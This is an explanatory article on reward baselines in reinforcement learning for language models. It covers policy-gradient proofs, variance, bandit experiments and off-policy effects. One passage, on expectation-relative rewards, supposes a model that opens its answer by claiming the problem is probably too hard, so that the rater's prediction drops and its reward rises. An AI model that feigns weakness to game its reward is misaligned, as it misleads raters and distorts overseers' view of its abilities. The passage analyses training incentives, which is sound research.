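# Biased performance predictions as reward baselines in reinforcement learning and human feedback

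## What is a reward baseline, and where do its predictions come from?

In reinforcement learning, a reward baseline is a number that the training algorithm subtracts from a reward before using it to update a model. The number is usually a prediction of how well the model was going to do anyway. When an attempt beats the prediction, training makes similar behaviour more likely, and when it falls short, training makes that behaviour less likely. The predictions can be wrong, sometimes consistently too high or too low. Some of these errors don't affect the average course of learning, but others change what the model ends up doing.

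In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Training requires a score but not a correct answer. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. In current systems, it is a neural network. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus any text the model has written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Many implementations instead treat the entire response as a single action, as Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

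The return is the total reward from a given point to the end of the episode. In language-model tasks, the only reward often comes at the last token, in which case the return is the grade on the finished answer. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) defines the value function as the expected return from a state when the policy chooses every later action. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state. It measures how much better that action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Value and advantage are determined by the policy and the task, but they can't be observed directly, so training uses estimates.

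Policy-gradient methods, the family to which most language-model training belongs, turn these quantities into an update:

Δθ = α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the parameters of the policy π, and α is a small step size. Moving the parameters in the direction given by the last factor makes action a more probable in state s. The middle factor, the return G minus the baseline b, determines whether the update goes in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. When b is close to the true value of the state, G − b is an estimate of the advantage.

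### One problem, three baselines

Take a language model that solves a certain maths problem in 30% of its attempts. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the value of the starting state is 0.3. The weight on each attempt depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Weight on a success | Weight on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | +1.0 | 0 |
| Correct (0.3) | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Too high (0.9) | +0.1 | −0.9 |

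Suppose a model answers correctly three times in ten, and the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a baseline, the model learns only from its successes, and the other seven attempts produce no update. This can still work, but only because wrong answers happen to score 0. If the grader instead gave 101 for a right answer and 100 for a wrong one, every attempt would be strongly reinforced, and noise would obscure the one-point difference between right and wrong. Subtracting a predicted reward of 100.3 reduces the weights to +0.7 and −0.3, the same as subtracting 0.3 from the original rewards.

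The correct baseline is the model's own average reward, so three successes at +0.7 and seven failures at −0.3 add up to zero.

In every row of the table, a success is worth exactly one point more than a failure. As long as the baseline does not depend on the answer the model gave, its error cancels out of the average update. This holds even for the baseline of 0.9, which gives successes little weight and failures so much that the weights sum to −6 over ten typical attempts. The error does affect single updates, and real training has a limited number of them. One failed attempt moves the parameters three times as far under a baseline of 0.9 as under 0.3.

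### Origins

The rule goes back to Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which named the family REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The offset is the baseline. Williams proved that, with one step size for all parameters, the average update follows the gradient of expected reward if the baseline is independent of the network's output given the input and the weights. His proof gave no reason to prefer one permitted baseline to another. He reported only a general belief that comparing rewards with past experience improved performance.

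Actor-critic methods are older still. Williams traced them to work by Barto, Sutton and Anderson in 1983 and by Sutton in 1984. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second learner that predicts reward. In the modern usage given in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an actor-critic method subtracts the critic's prediction and also uses the critic to estimate the return, whereas REINFORCE waits for the episode to finish and adds up the rewards.

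### Where the prediction comes from

The source that needs the least computation is a running average of past rewards. After each attempt, the algorithm mixes a fraction of the newest reward into the old average. Williams described this method and credited the underlying idea, reinforcement comparison, to Sutton. Its weakness is that every problem gets the same baseline. If the model solves 90% of the problems in its training set, the running average sits near 0.9, and the hard problem with the 30% success rate gets a baseline of 0.9 as well. This is accurate for the training set as a whole but far too high for that problem.

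Some recent methods still average rewards but narrow the set of rewards they include. *BV-Blend* (2026) combines rewards from current attempts at a prompt with past rewards on prompts of similar meaning. In *BASIS* (2026), the model makes only one attempt per prompt, and the baseline is a weighted average of rewards across the batch.

A learned critic can do better in principle, because it takes the state as input and can therefore make a separate prediction for each problem and revise it partway through an answer. In the running example, a good critic would output 0.3 for the bare problem, perhaps 0.6 after a promising first step, and 0.05 after an arithmetic error that ruins the answer. Training fits the critic to the returns that attempts receive, typically by minimizing the squared difference between prediction and return. In language-model work the critic is usually another large network,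 which needs a lot of additional memory, though *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) avoids some of this by deriving its value estimates from the policy's internal states. Like any trained model, a critic can be systematically wrong about kinds of text it has rarely seen.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best-known algorithm that trains a critic in this way. It samples responses from the current policy and takes a few update steps on them. Its objective gives no further benefit for changing an action's probability beyond a set amount in the desired direction. Early work on chat assistants built on PPO because ChatGPT's developers were widely understood to have used a variant of it.

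The third source is a group of attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek's 2024 DeepSeekMath paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's limit on update size but drops the critic. The model answers each prompt several times, and the group's average reward becomes the baseline. If two of eight attempts succeed, the baseline is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Standard GRPO then divides these numbers by the spread of rewards within the group. Every token in a response receives the same weight, so the method cannot reward a good opening while penalising a bad ending.

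Lambert gives two reasons for dropping the critic: it saves the memory an extra model would need, and researchers have not settled on good practice for training a value function from a language model. But according to *EVPO* (2026), developers of frameworks such as RAGEN brought the critic back for long tasks with many turns, because a single weight for a whole trajectory divides credit poorly among its parts.

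A human rater's expectations may also act as a baseline, though unlike other baselines, they are not subtracted in code. Someone rating answers out of ten might give a decent proof an eight if they expected the system to do badly, and the same proof a six if they expected it to do well. If so, the score already reflects a prediction when it reaches the training algorithm, which then subtracts a baseline of its own. Whether raters do this is an empirical question.

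Rater bias can arise only where people do the grading, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's responses, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, then train the policy on the reward model's scores. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. Because the reward model learns from raters' judgements, it can pick up their habits and apply them to every response it scores.

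In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades the model's output. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) contrasts RLHF's learned reward model with checks such as a unit test or an exact match against a known answer. DeepSeekMath and its successor DeepSeek-R1 popularized the approach, which is now standard for open models that reason at length. A unit test does not predict the reward, but the algorithm that uses its result still needs a baseline. PPO and GRPO are ways of updating a policy, while RLHF and RLVR describe where rewards come from, so developers can combine either algorithm with either kind of reward.

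### Bias and noise

A prediction can be wrong because of bias or noise. A critic that outputs 0.9 every time for the problem with a 30% success rate has a bias of 0.6, and querying it again will not help. That bias goes away only if the critic improves. The average reward of a group of eight attempts is unbiased but noisy. It will typically land about 0.16 away from 0.3, and in roughly 6% of groups all eight attempts fail, which puts the baseline at zero. Over many groups the baseline averages 0.3, and larger groups reduce the noise.

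The same two words also describe the update, but a word that fits the prediction may not fit the update. The constant baseline of 0.9 is a biased prediction, yet it leaves the average update unbiased and generally makes individual updates noisier. A prediction that is right on average can still bias the update if it depends on the response being scored. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* states that a baseline can use the prompt, and anything else that is independent of the sampled response given that prompt, without biasing the update.

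### Three places where a prediction can enter

The harm a wrong prediction does depends on how the training algorithm uses it. So far, the algorithm has only subtracted the prediction from the real return. The return, including the final grade, still counts in full, and the prediction shifts the zero point from which the algorithm measures success and failure. If the prediction comes before the action, its error shifts the result by the same amount for every action the model might have taken.

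An algorithm can instead substitute a prediction for rewards it has not yet observed, which is called bootstrapping. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) calculates the advantage of a piece of text this way, as the critic's prediction after the text minus its prediction before. Suppose the critic predicts a 0.3 chance of success from the problem alone and 0.8 once the model has written half a solution. That half receives a weight of +0.5 before anything has been graded. If that half contains a mistake that cuts the true chance of success to 0.1, the correct weight is −0.2, so the critic's error rewards text that should have been penalized. The error is specific to this way of starting the problem, so it does not affect the alternatives equally.

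Most systems that bootstrap do so partially. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) has a setting, λ, that runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the advantage estimate uses the full observed return, and the critic serves only as a baseline. At λ = 0 the estimate instead uses the critic's next prediction plus any reward that arrives in between, and language-model tasks normally give no reward before the end. Raising λ lowers the bias of the estimate and increases its noise. Wen and colleagues say that typical PPO-based RLHF uses a λ of about 0.95, that existing RLVR methods use values very close to 1, and that GRPO's group average amounts to λ = 1. Their method uses λ = 0, but only on problems where the critic's predictions have already proved accurate, and it applies the critic to stretches of up to 10,000 tokens at a time.

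Finally, a prediction can be part of the reward. An expectation-relative reward is performance minus predicted performance, so the goal of training becomes beating the prediction. If the model cannot influence the prediction, this is equivalent to using an ordinary baseline, but often it can. Suppose the model's answer begins with a statement that the problem is probably too hard for it, and the rater's prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.3. A correct solution then receives a reward of 0.7 instead of 0.1, so training can favour appearing weak as well as performing well. An ordinary baseline does not create this incentive, because the algorithm compares the statement with a prediction made before it, and the final grade on the solution is the same with or without the statement.

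## When does a wrong baseline do no harm on average?

A baseline error that is the same for every action cancels out of the average update, but the short algebraic proof of this assumes conditions that real training code often violates.

### The proof

Take one state s, in which the policy picks action a with probability π(a | s). Leaving out the step size, the average update over the actions the policy might sample is

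E[(G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)] = E[G · ∇ log π(a | s)] − E[b · ∇ log π(a | s)]

The term with G is the update without any baseline. The term with b is everything the baseline adds, so the task is to show that it equals zero. If b does not depend on the action, it is a constant as far as this average is concerned and comes out in front. What remains is the average of ∇ log π, with each action weighted by its probability:

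Σ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ π(a | s) · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

The gradient of an action's log probability is the gradient of its probability divided by the probability itself. Averaging over actions multiplies each term by that same probability, which cancels the division and leaves the sum of the probabilities' gradients. This sum equals the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. A policy cannot make all its actions more likely at once, so giving them all the same extra reward does not change the average gradient.

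This result holds even if b is a poor prediction. b can even be random, as Lehmann notes, provided the randomness is unrelated to the action. Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented in 2001, describe earlier work in which two specialists, Marbach and Tsitsiklis, overlooked this. Marbach and Tsitsiklis wrote that any baseline other than the average reward adds a bias proportional to its error. They had not noticed that the constant of proportionality is zero, so the baseline adds no bias.

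When an answer has many tokens, the same argument applies at each token, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far. *Group Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the baseline at each step may depend on the current state and all earlier states and actions, but not on the current action. A critic's prediction may therefore change after every token without biasing the update.

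### A policy with two responses

Suppose a model can give only two responses to a problem. It gives the right one, which earns a reward of 1, with probability p = 0.3, and the wrong one, which earns 0, with probability 0.7. A single parameter, the logit z, sets p = 1/(1 + e^−z), so raising z makes the right response more likely. Williams used the same kind of unit as an example in 1992. The gradient ∇ log π with respect to z is 1 − p = 0.7 for the right response and −p = −0.3 for the wrong one.

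A right response therefore produces a gradient of 0.7(1 − b), and a wrong one produces (0 − b) × (−0.3) = 0.3b. The average is

0.3 × 0.7(1 − b) + 0.7 × 0.3b = 0.21(1 − b) + 0.21b = 0.21

The baseline has dropped out, but it still affects how far single samples land from 0.21. A right response misses the average by 0.7(0.7 − b) and a wrong one by −0.3(0.7 − b). The variance, which is the average squared miss, is

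0.3 × 0.49(0.7 − b)² + 0.7 × 0.09(0.7 − b)² = 0.21 × (0.7 − b)²

| Baseline | Gradient from a right response | Gradient from a wrong response | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| 0.3 (correct prediction) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.008 |

The variance is zero at b = 0.7, not at the correct prediction, because both responses then raise the logit by the same amount. Compared with the correct prediction, overestimating by 0.6 cuts the variance to a quarter, while underestimating by 0.6 makes it about six times as large.

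With b = −0.3, a wrong response gets a positive weight, so a single update on it makes it more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a value network consistently underestimates certain states, many actions there will look artificially good in this way. But right responses produce larger updates, and the logit still rises by 0.21 on average, as the row for −0.3 shows.

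A bad baseline can add a lot of noise. *Lecture 20*, by Grosse and Ba, gives an example in which wrong answers earn 10 and right ones 11, which is equivalent to using a baseline of −10 with rewards of 0 and 1. In the two-response problem, this baseline would give a variance of about 24, and training would have to average roughly 550 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the 0.21 signal.

### The least noisy baseline

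Dayan worked out the best baseline for two actions in 1990. As Weaver and Tao describe it, the formula weights each action's expected reward by the probability of the other action. In this example, that gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Dayan's baseline did better than the mean reward in his experiments. The result can look perverse, since the baseline that minimizes noise for a model that gets the problem right 90% of the time is 0.1.

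The explanation is that the rarer response has the larger gradient. At p = 0.3, the squared gradient of log π is 0.49 for the right response and 0.09 for the wrong one, so a poorly chosen weight on the right response adds much more noise. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general formula, which for a single state is

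b* = E[‖∇ log π‖² · G] / E[‖∇ log π‖²]

The baseline that minimizes variance, b*, is an average of the returns weighted by each sample's squared gradient. Any other baseline provably adds a variance equal to its squared distance from b*, weighted by the squared gradients. In the two-response problem, the minimum variance is zero and the weight is 0.21, which gives the formula above.

Papers on language models often describe the best baseline more simply. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, gives the true value function as the baseline that minimises variance, whereas *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) points out that the mean reward is not the optimal constant. Lehmann's derivation shows where the simpler version comes from. It assumes that the size of the gradient and the error in the predicted return are independent,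 which makes the value function the best choice.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the task. With two responses it is poor, because the reward determines the exact size of the gradient. The link between reward and gradient size is probably weaker when a model chooses among a huge number of long answers, some right and some wrong. Weaver and Tao found that in tasks that run indefinitely, the best constant baseline approaches the average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In their three-state test problem, the best baseline rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to very nearly the average at 0.99.

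Computing a separate gradient for every token takes too much computation for language models. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, instead estimate each gradient's size from the probabilities the model has already computed. Tokens the model was almost certain to write get very little weight, and the weight rises with the model's uncertainty. These weights accumulate along the response, so the baseline changes from token to token. With groups of four responses per prompt, their method matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. Changing the baseline can therefore save a lot of computation even when it has almost no effect on the average gradient.

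### What the proof assumes

The cancellation depends on five conditions:

- The baseline does not depend on the action it scores. If it does, its errors can favour some actions over others.
- The samples come from the current policy. With older data, ∇ log π no longer averages to zero unless the algorithm reweights the samples, so the baseline's error enters the update.
- The algorithm uses the full observed return. When a critic's prediction replaces later rewards, the critic's errors bias the gradient.
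- Nobody drops samples because of their rewards. After such filtering, the remaining actions no longer occur with the policy's own probabilities.
- The algorithm does not divide by a statistic of the same samples. Dividing by the spread of rewards, for instance, changes how much each prompt counts.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced GAE, states the condition about returns explicitly. The critic's accuracy has no effect on the average gradient at λ = 1, but an inexact critic biases it at λ = 0.

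A baseline can also depend on the action indirectly, through the reward. Williams's theorem therefore does not cover a running average that already includes the current reward. For several responses to one prompt, *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) requires each response's baseline to be independent of that response's own reward. An ordinary group average breaks this rule because it includes that reward. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias negligible, and it shrinks in proportion to one over the group size.

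### Baselines that depend on the action

Some researchers have deliberately broken the independence condition by subtracting a critic's prediction of the return for each action, which should remove more noise than subtracting one number for the whole state. But in the two-response problem, a perfect critic would predict 1 for the right response and 0 for the wrong one, so the return minus the prediction would always be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

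A correction term, the gradient of the critic's average prediction under the policy, can offset the bias from subtracting those predictions. If the critic predicts that the right response will earn d more than the wrong one, subtracting its predictions lowers the average gradient by 0.21d, and the correction term adds 0.21d back. The average gradient is then 0.21 again, whether or not d is accurate, but only if the code scales both parts equally.

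Several methods published in 2017 and 2018, including Q-Prop, Stein control variates and LAX, used baselines that depend on the action. Their developers reported faster learning or far less noise, and claimed that the methods added no bias. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) checked these results by measuring the sources of the noise and reviewing the published code.

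The variance of the gradient has three parts, due to which states the policy visits, which action it samples there, and what happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part due to the sampled action. In tests on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, an ordinary baseline had already made that part small compared with the noise from later events, at least when the algorithm used full returns. With GAE, which reduces the later noise, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped. But the learned ones did no better than learned baselines that used only the state, and both were much noisier than the ideal.

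Q-Prop's large gains in the original experiments came from a bias in how the code scaled the update. The code divided the return minus the critic's prediction by its standard deviation across the batch, but did not divide the correction term. If the standard deviation is 2, the algorithm subtracts half of the prediction and adds back all of it. The update then partly follows the critic's estimates of which actions are good, including its mistakes. When Tucker and colleagues divided both parts, Q-Prop performed about as well as the comparison method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the forerunner of PPO. The biased version beat both TRPO and the corrected Q-Prop on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, while all three did about equally well on CartPole, a simple balancing task.

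The paper on Stein control variates reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude. Tucker and colleagues traced these reductions to a poorly trained value function in the comparison method. Adding an ordinary state-dependent baseline reduced the variance by a similar amount.

The Stein code also fitted its baseline to a batch of data and then used that baseline to compute the gradient on the same batch. A large enough network can memorise the returns in a batch, including the effects of the sampled actions, so subtracting the baseline leaves the policy nothing to learn from. When Tucker and colleagues updated the policy first and fitted the baseline afterwards, the action-dependent version did no better than the state-dependent one. The original, biased procedure performed best on Humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah.

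The LAX code had two bugs of a more ordinary kind. It measured the variance of a gradient estimate that neither method in the comparison used, and it estimated the advantage differently for the two methods. With both bugs fixed, LAX did not improve on a state-dependent baseline on the control task that Tucker and colleagues tested.

The Q-Prop and Humanoid results are evidence that bias can help, since the biased code learned faster than the corrected code. They don't support the original explanation that the methods reduced noise without adding bias. Most of these comparisons also used GAE with a learned critic, so even the corrected, "unbiased" versions kept the bias from bootstrapping.

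Tucker and colleagues got a more reliable gain from improving the ordinary value function. Episodes in these benchmarks have a fixed length, but the usual value functions did not include the time remaining, so they could not predict that returns shrink near the end. A value function that included it outperformed the standard one, with or without an extra action-dependent baseline, on all three simulated robots they tried. They thought action-dependent baselines might still help in tasks where a single action can decide the outcome, such as walking along the edge of a cliff, but they did not test any such tasks.

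## How can a wrong baseline change the policy that training ends with?

The cancellation proof applies only to the average of one update from a fixed policy. Training makes many updates, and each one changes which responses the policy samples next. A run that samples bad responses early can end with a different policy from a run that samples good ones, and the baseline affects how often that happens. If the training data come from another policy, the baseline also changes the average update. Both effects can occur even when the algorithm uses the full observed return.

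### Repeating whatever the policy tried

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) separated the baseline's effect on the final policy from the effect of noise in *Beyond variance reduction*. They compared a baseline 0.5 above the minimum-variance baseline, b*, with one 0.5 below it. Both give the same average update and are equally noisy, so any difference in the outcome of training must have another cause.

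Their first test was a three-armed bandit, a task in which the policy picks one of three actions (arms), receives a reward and starts again. The arms always gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. At the start, the policy had a probability of about 0.6% of picking the best arm, 12% for the second and 88% for the worst. With the baseline set 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline, b*, policies quickly settled on a single arm, and in some of the 15 runs it was the one with a reward of 0.7. With the baseline 0.5 above b*, all 15 runs ended on the best arm, though they could take longer. Some runs with b* itself ended on the wrong arm. With the value function as the baseline, none did, but learning was slow.

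The baseline affects the final policy through the sign of the reward minus the baseline. When the baseline is very low, almost every reward exceeds it, so almost every update makes the sampled action more likely, even if the action was poor. The policy then samples that action more often and reinforces it again, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. With a high baseline, most rewards fall below it, so the sampled action usually becomes less likely and the policy samples other actions more often.

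This also explains why the value function did better than b*. As a policy improves, its good actions become common and count for less in b*, so the value function is usually higher than b* late in training.

### How a run gets trapped

These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. For a policy with one parameter per action, the update adds α(r − b)/π(a) to the parameter of the sampled action. Dividing by π(a) makes updates for rare actions very large and keeps updates for common actions from shrinking as the policy becomes deterministic.

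With a baseline of −1 in the two-response problem, a right response raises the logit by 2α/p, and a wrong one lowers it by α/(1 − p). The expected change is +α, as it is for any baseline. But if the probability p of the right response starts at 0.3 and the step size α is 0.5, three wrong responses in a row lower p to 0.17, then 0.10, then 0.06. Each wrong response makes the next one more likely, and the policy has about a 44% chance of never giving the right response.

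The average update is still correct because drawing the right response would raise the logit by a large amount, about 16 at p = 0.06. Runs that draw it recover at once, and the others never receive the correction.

Chung and colleagues ran this two-armed bandit 100 times at each of three step sizes, with b = −1 and 200 steps per run. The share of runs that ended on the worse arm rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. They also proved that with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, the policy has a positive probability of choosing the worse arm forever.

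Variance can't explain this. In the same two-armed problem, they proved that a baseline more than 1 below b* can trap the policy, while one less than 1 from b* leads to the better arm. For a baseline 1 or more above b*, they proved only that the logit eventually passes any given level, after which it might fall back. A baseline that is too low can trap the policy because b* is close to 1 when the policy is almost always wrong, so a baseline more than 1 below b* is negative. That is lower than the reward for the wrong response, so training reinforces that response.

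With three arms, the policy can fail to reach the best arm even with the minimum-variance baseline, b*. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, b* is about 0.57, which is below the second arm's reward of 0.7. Drawing the second arm therefore makes it more likely, and b* then drifts down towards 0.5, so it stays below 0.7. Chung and colleagues proved that the policy can go on choosing this arm forever. With any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1, the updates are noisier, but the policy reaches the best arm with probability 1 because only that arm's reward is above the baseline.

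Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the two highest rewards. Pass/fail grading makes this easy because every number strictly between 0 and 1 separates right answers from wrong ones, so 0.3 and 0.9 are both safe baselines for the maths problem. The trap can occur only with partial credit, which lets a mediocre answer score above the baseline, or with a prediction outside the range of possible rewards.

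### Why the value function is just high enough

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proves that the natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 if the baseline is the true value function and the step size is suitable. The gap to the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so variance reduction can't explain why it works.

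They explain this by how fast a policy becomes certain. Suppose the policy keeps drawing the same mediocre action a. The probability that it draws a at every future step is the product of π(a) over those steps. That product is positive if the probability left for other actions, 1 − π(a), shrinks faster than 1/t, and zero if it shrinks at 1/t or more slowly. Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, each draw raises the parameter for a by at least a fixed amount. 1 − π(a) then shrinks exponentially, so there is a positive probability that the policy draws a forever.

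With the value function as the baseline, the updates shrink as the policy comes to pick a almost every time, because the policy's average reward is then nearly r(a) and r(a) minus the baseline is nearly zero. The parameter grows only like log t, and the total probability of the other actions shrinks like 1/t, which is just slow enough that the policy eventually draws a better one. The value then rises above r(a), and further draws of a make a less likely.

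A policy can take a very long time to move away from a suboptimal action. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, Mei and colleagues started the policy with an 88% probability of choosing an action whose mean reward was 0.95, when the best action's was 0.97. The policy needed about 8 million updates to move away from the worse action.

The proof requires the true value function, and Mei and colleagues left estimated baselines as an open question, but their argument does show what a constant error would do under the natural gradient. Even a small constant underestimate removes the protection. If the baseline is always 0.1 too low, r(a) minus the baseline settles at 0.1 instead of zero, so the parameter for a grows steadily and the policy can get trapped again. If the baseline is always 0.1 too high, this trap does not arise, because the policy's most probable action loses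 probability whenever the policy draws it.

### What holds for the ordinary gradient

These proofs of failure all concern the natural gradient, but language-model training normally starts from the ordinary gradient. In the two-response problem, the ordinary update is the natural update multiplied by p(1 − p), so it shrinks as the policy becomes certain. With an initial p of 0.3, a step size of 0.5 and a baseline of −1, the ordinary update would still leave the right response with a probability of about 2% after a hundred wrong responses in a row. The natural update would push that probability below 0.2% after ten.

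Chung and colleagues proved that with two arms, the ordinary gradient converges to the better arm with any bounded baseline, as long as the step size decays at a standard rate. The proof doesn't limit how long this takes, and in their experiments a negative baseline could still leave the policy near the worse arm for a long time. On the three-armed bandit, starting from equal probabilities, some runs with the low baseline had not reached the best arm by the end of training, while all runs with the other baselines had. When the policy started with 48.7% probability on each of the two worse arms, a few runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to reach the best arm.

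The evidence from tasks with several states is less consistent. In a small grid with a nearby goal worth 0.8 and a distant one worth 1, higher baselines made the ordinary gradient more likely to find the distant goal, until noise dominated. In a larger grid of four rooms, the natural gradient with a baseline 1 below b* produced policies that reached no goal, but with the ordinary gradient, baselines equally far above and below b* gave similar results. When Chung and colleagues scaled the shifts from b* to the size of the updates, the higher baseline kept the policy more varied but led to lower returns.

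### An estimator that makes the effect stronger

The usual gradient estimator for a softmax policy adjusts every action's parameter after each draw. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2022) studies a version that changes only the sampled action's parameter, adding the reward minus the baseline, R − b. If b equals the policy's average reward, the two versions make the same update on average. If b is too high by d, the alternate version also lowers each parameter, on average, by d times that action's probability. This lowers the parameters of common actions the most, so the policy becomes more even. An underestimate favours the actions that are already common.

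Here a baseline error changes the average update even with on-policy data, because the factor that multiplies the baseline no longer averages to zero. Garg and colleagues proved that with a fixed baseline above all the rewards, the average update moves the policy towards a mixture of actions. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and a baseline of 4, that mixture gives the three actions probabilities of 18%, 27% and 55%, so the best action is the most likely but never becomes certain. A fixed baseline below all the rewards drives the policy away from the corresponding mixture and can push it towards a single bad action.

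In the experiments, the baseline started at 4 or −4 and then followed a running average of rewards, so the error faded with time. Starting at 4 greatly helped the alternate estimator escape a policy that had settled on a bad action. Starting at −4 made the alternate estimator perform worse than the usual one, even when the policy began with equal probabilities for all actions. The starting value affected the usual estimator in the same direction, but less strongly.

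An out-of-date critic can produce the same kind of error by accident. Garg and colleagues swapped the left and right actions halfway through training in Mountain Car, a task of driving an underpowered car up a hill. The critic had learned to predict a return of about −200, so its predictions were too high when returns suddenly became much worse. The policy became more random, and the agent relearned the task. An agent using the usual estimator, with the settings that had worked best before the swap, did not recover.

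### Evidence from language models

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) tested different relative weights for successes and failures while training language models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on code and software tasks. They subtracted the group's average from each reward, then divided the negative differences by a constant δ. For a problem with a 30% success rate, δ = 0.5 gives successes and failures the same relative weights as a baseline of 0.46, and δ = 2 the same as a baseline of 0.18. The method also changes how much each problem counts, so the test does not isolate the baseline's effect.

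Decugis and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens. Extra weight on successes made entropy collapse, and extra weight on failures raised it, which is the direction the bandit results would suggest. But higher entropy did not necessarily mean a better policy. With too much weight on failures, the 7-billion-parameter model began to lose what it had learned before reinforcement learning. The researchers recommend starting with equal weight on successes and failures, and adding weight to failures only if entropy collapses.

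Part of the proposed explanation is that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each parameter. When the weights in a group add up to more than zero, the update pushes down every token that the policy did not sample, in proportion to its probability. This push is tiny for a rare token and would hardly matter under plain gradient steps, but Adam enlarges it until rare tokens move about as far as common ones. Occasional samples of the rare token would cancel these pushes on average, but those samples may never occur in a run of limited length, which is how the bandit runs got trapped.

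### Training on another policy's data

So far, the policy has learned from its own samples. Often the data are older: generating answers is slow, so systems reuse them for many updates or generate them on separate machines with an outdated copy of the model. Write μ for the policy that produced the data and π for the policy in training. Lowering the baseline from b to b − δ changes the average update to

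E_μ[(G − b + δ) · ∇ log π] = E_μ[(G − b) · ∇ log π] + δ · E_μ[∇ log π]

The extra term is δ times the gradient of the average log probability that π gives to the data. Supervised training follows the same gradient to teach a model to imitate examples, so lowering the baseline by δ also trains π to imitate μ, and raising it pushes π away from μ. When π and μ are the same, the term is zero and the earlier proof applies. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) splits the update in the same way, into ordinary REINFORCE plus imitation of an older policy's responses.

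In the two-response problem, the pull on the logit is the old policy's success rate minus the current policy's. If the data come from a policy that was right 30% of the time and the current policy is right 50% of the time, the pull is −0.2. Lowering the baseline from 0.3 to −0.2 then reduces the average gradient from 0.21 to 0.11, so with only two responses, imitation just slows the policy's improvement.

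Importance weighting can remove the effect. It multiplies each sample by π/μ, the sample's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, which makes ∇ log π average to zero again. Chung and colleagues proved that with this correction the natural gradient finds the best arm for any bounded baseline, as long as the policy that collects the data keeps trying every arm often enough. For long answers, however, the ratio can become very large because it is a product over all the tokens. If each token of a 1,000-token answer is 1% more likely under the policy being trained, the answer's weight is about 21,000.

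### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, left out the correction and deliberately lowered the baseline. They derived the final policy when training on fixed data with one parameter per response. If the baseline is below the data policy's average reward, the final policy is at least as good as the data policy and usually still gives several responses nonzero probability. If the baseline equals the average, the final policy generally produces only the response with the largest value of μ × (r − b). This favours responses that were already common, so that response may not be the best one. If the baseline is above the average, the final policy also depends on the initial policy.

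For example, suppose three responses earn 1, 0.7 and 0, and the data policy produces them with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. Its average reward is 0.52. With a baseline of 0.52, training ends with only the 0.7 response, because 0.6 × 0.18 is larger than 0.1 × 0.48. With a baseline of 0.3, the formula of Arnal and colleagues raises the best response only slightly, from 10% to 11%, and gives the 0.7 response the other 89%. If each new policy generates the data for the next round and the baseline stays at 0.3, the best response rises to 18%, 28% and 41% over the next three rounds.

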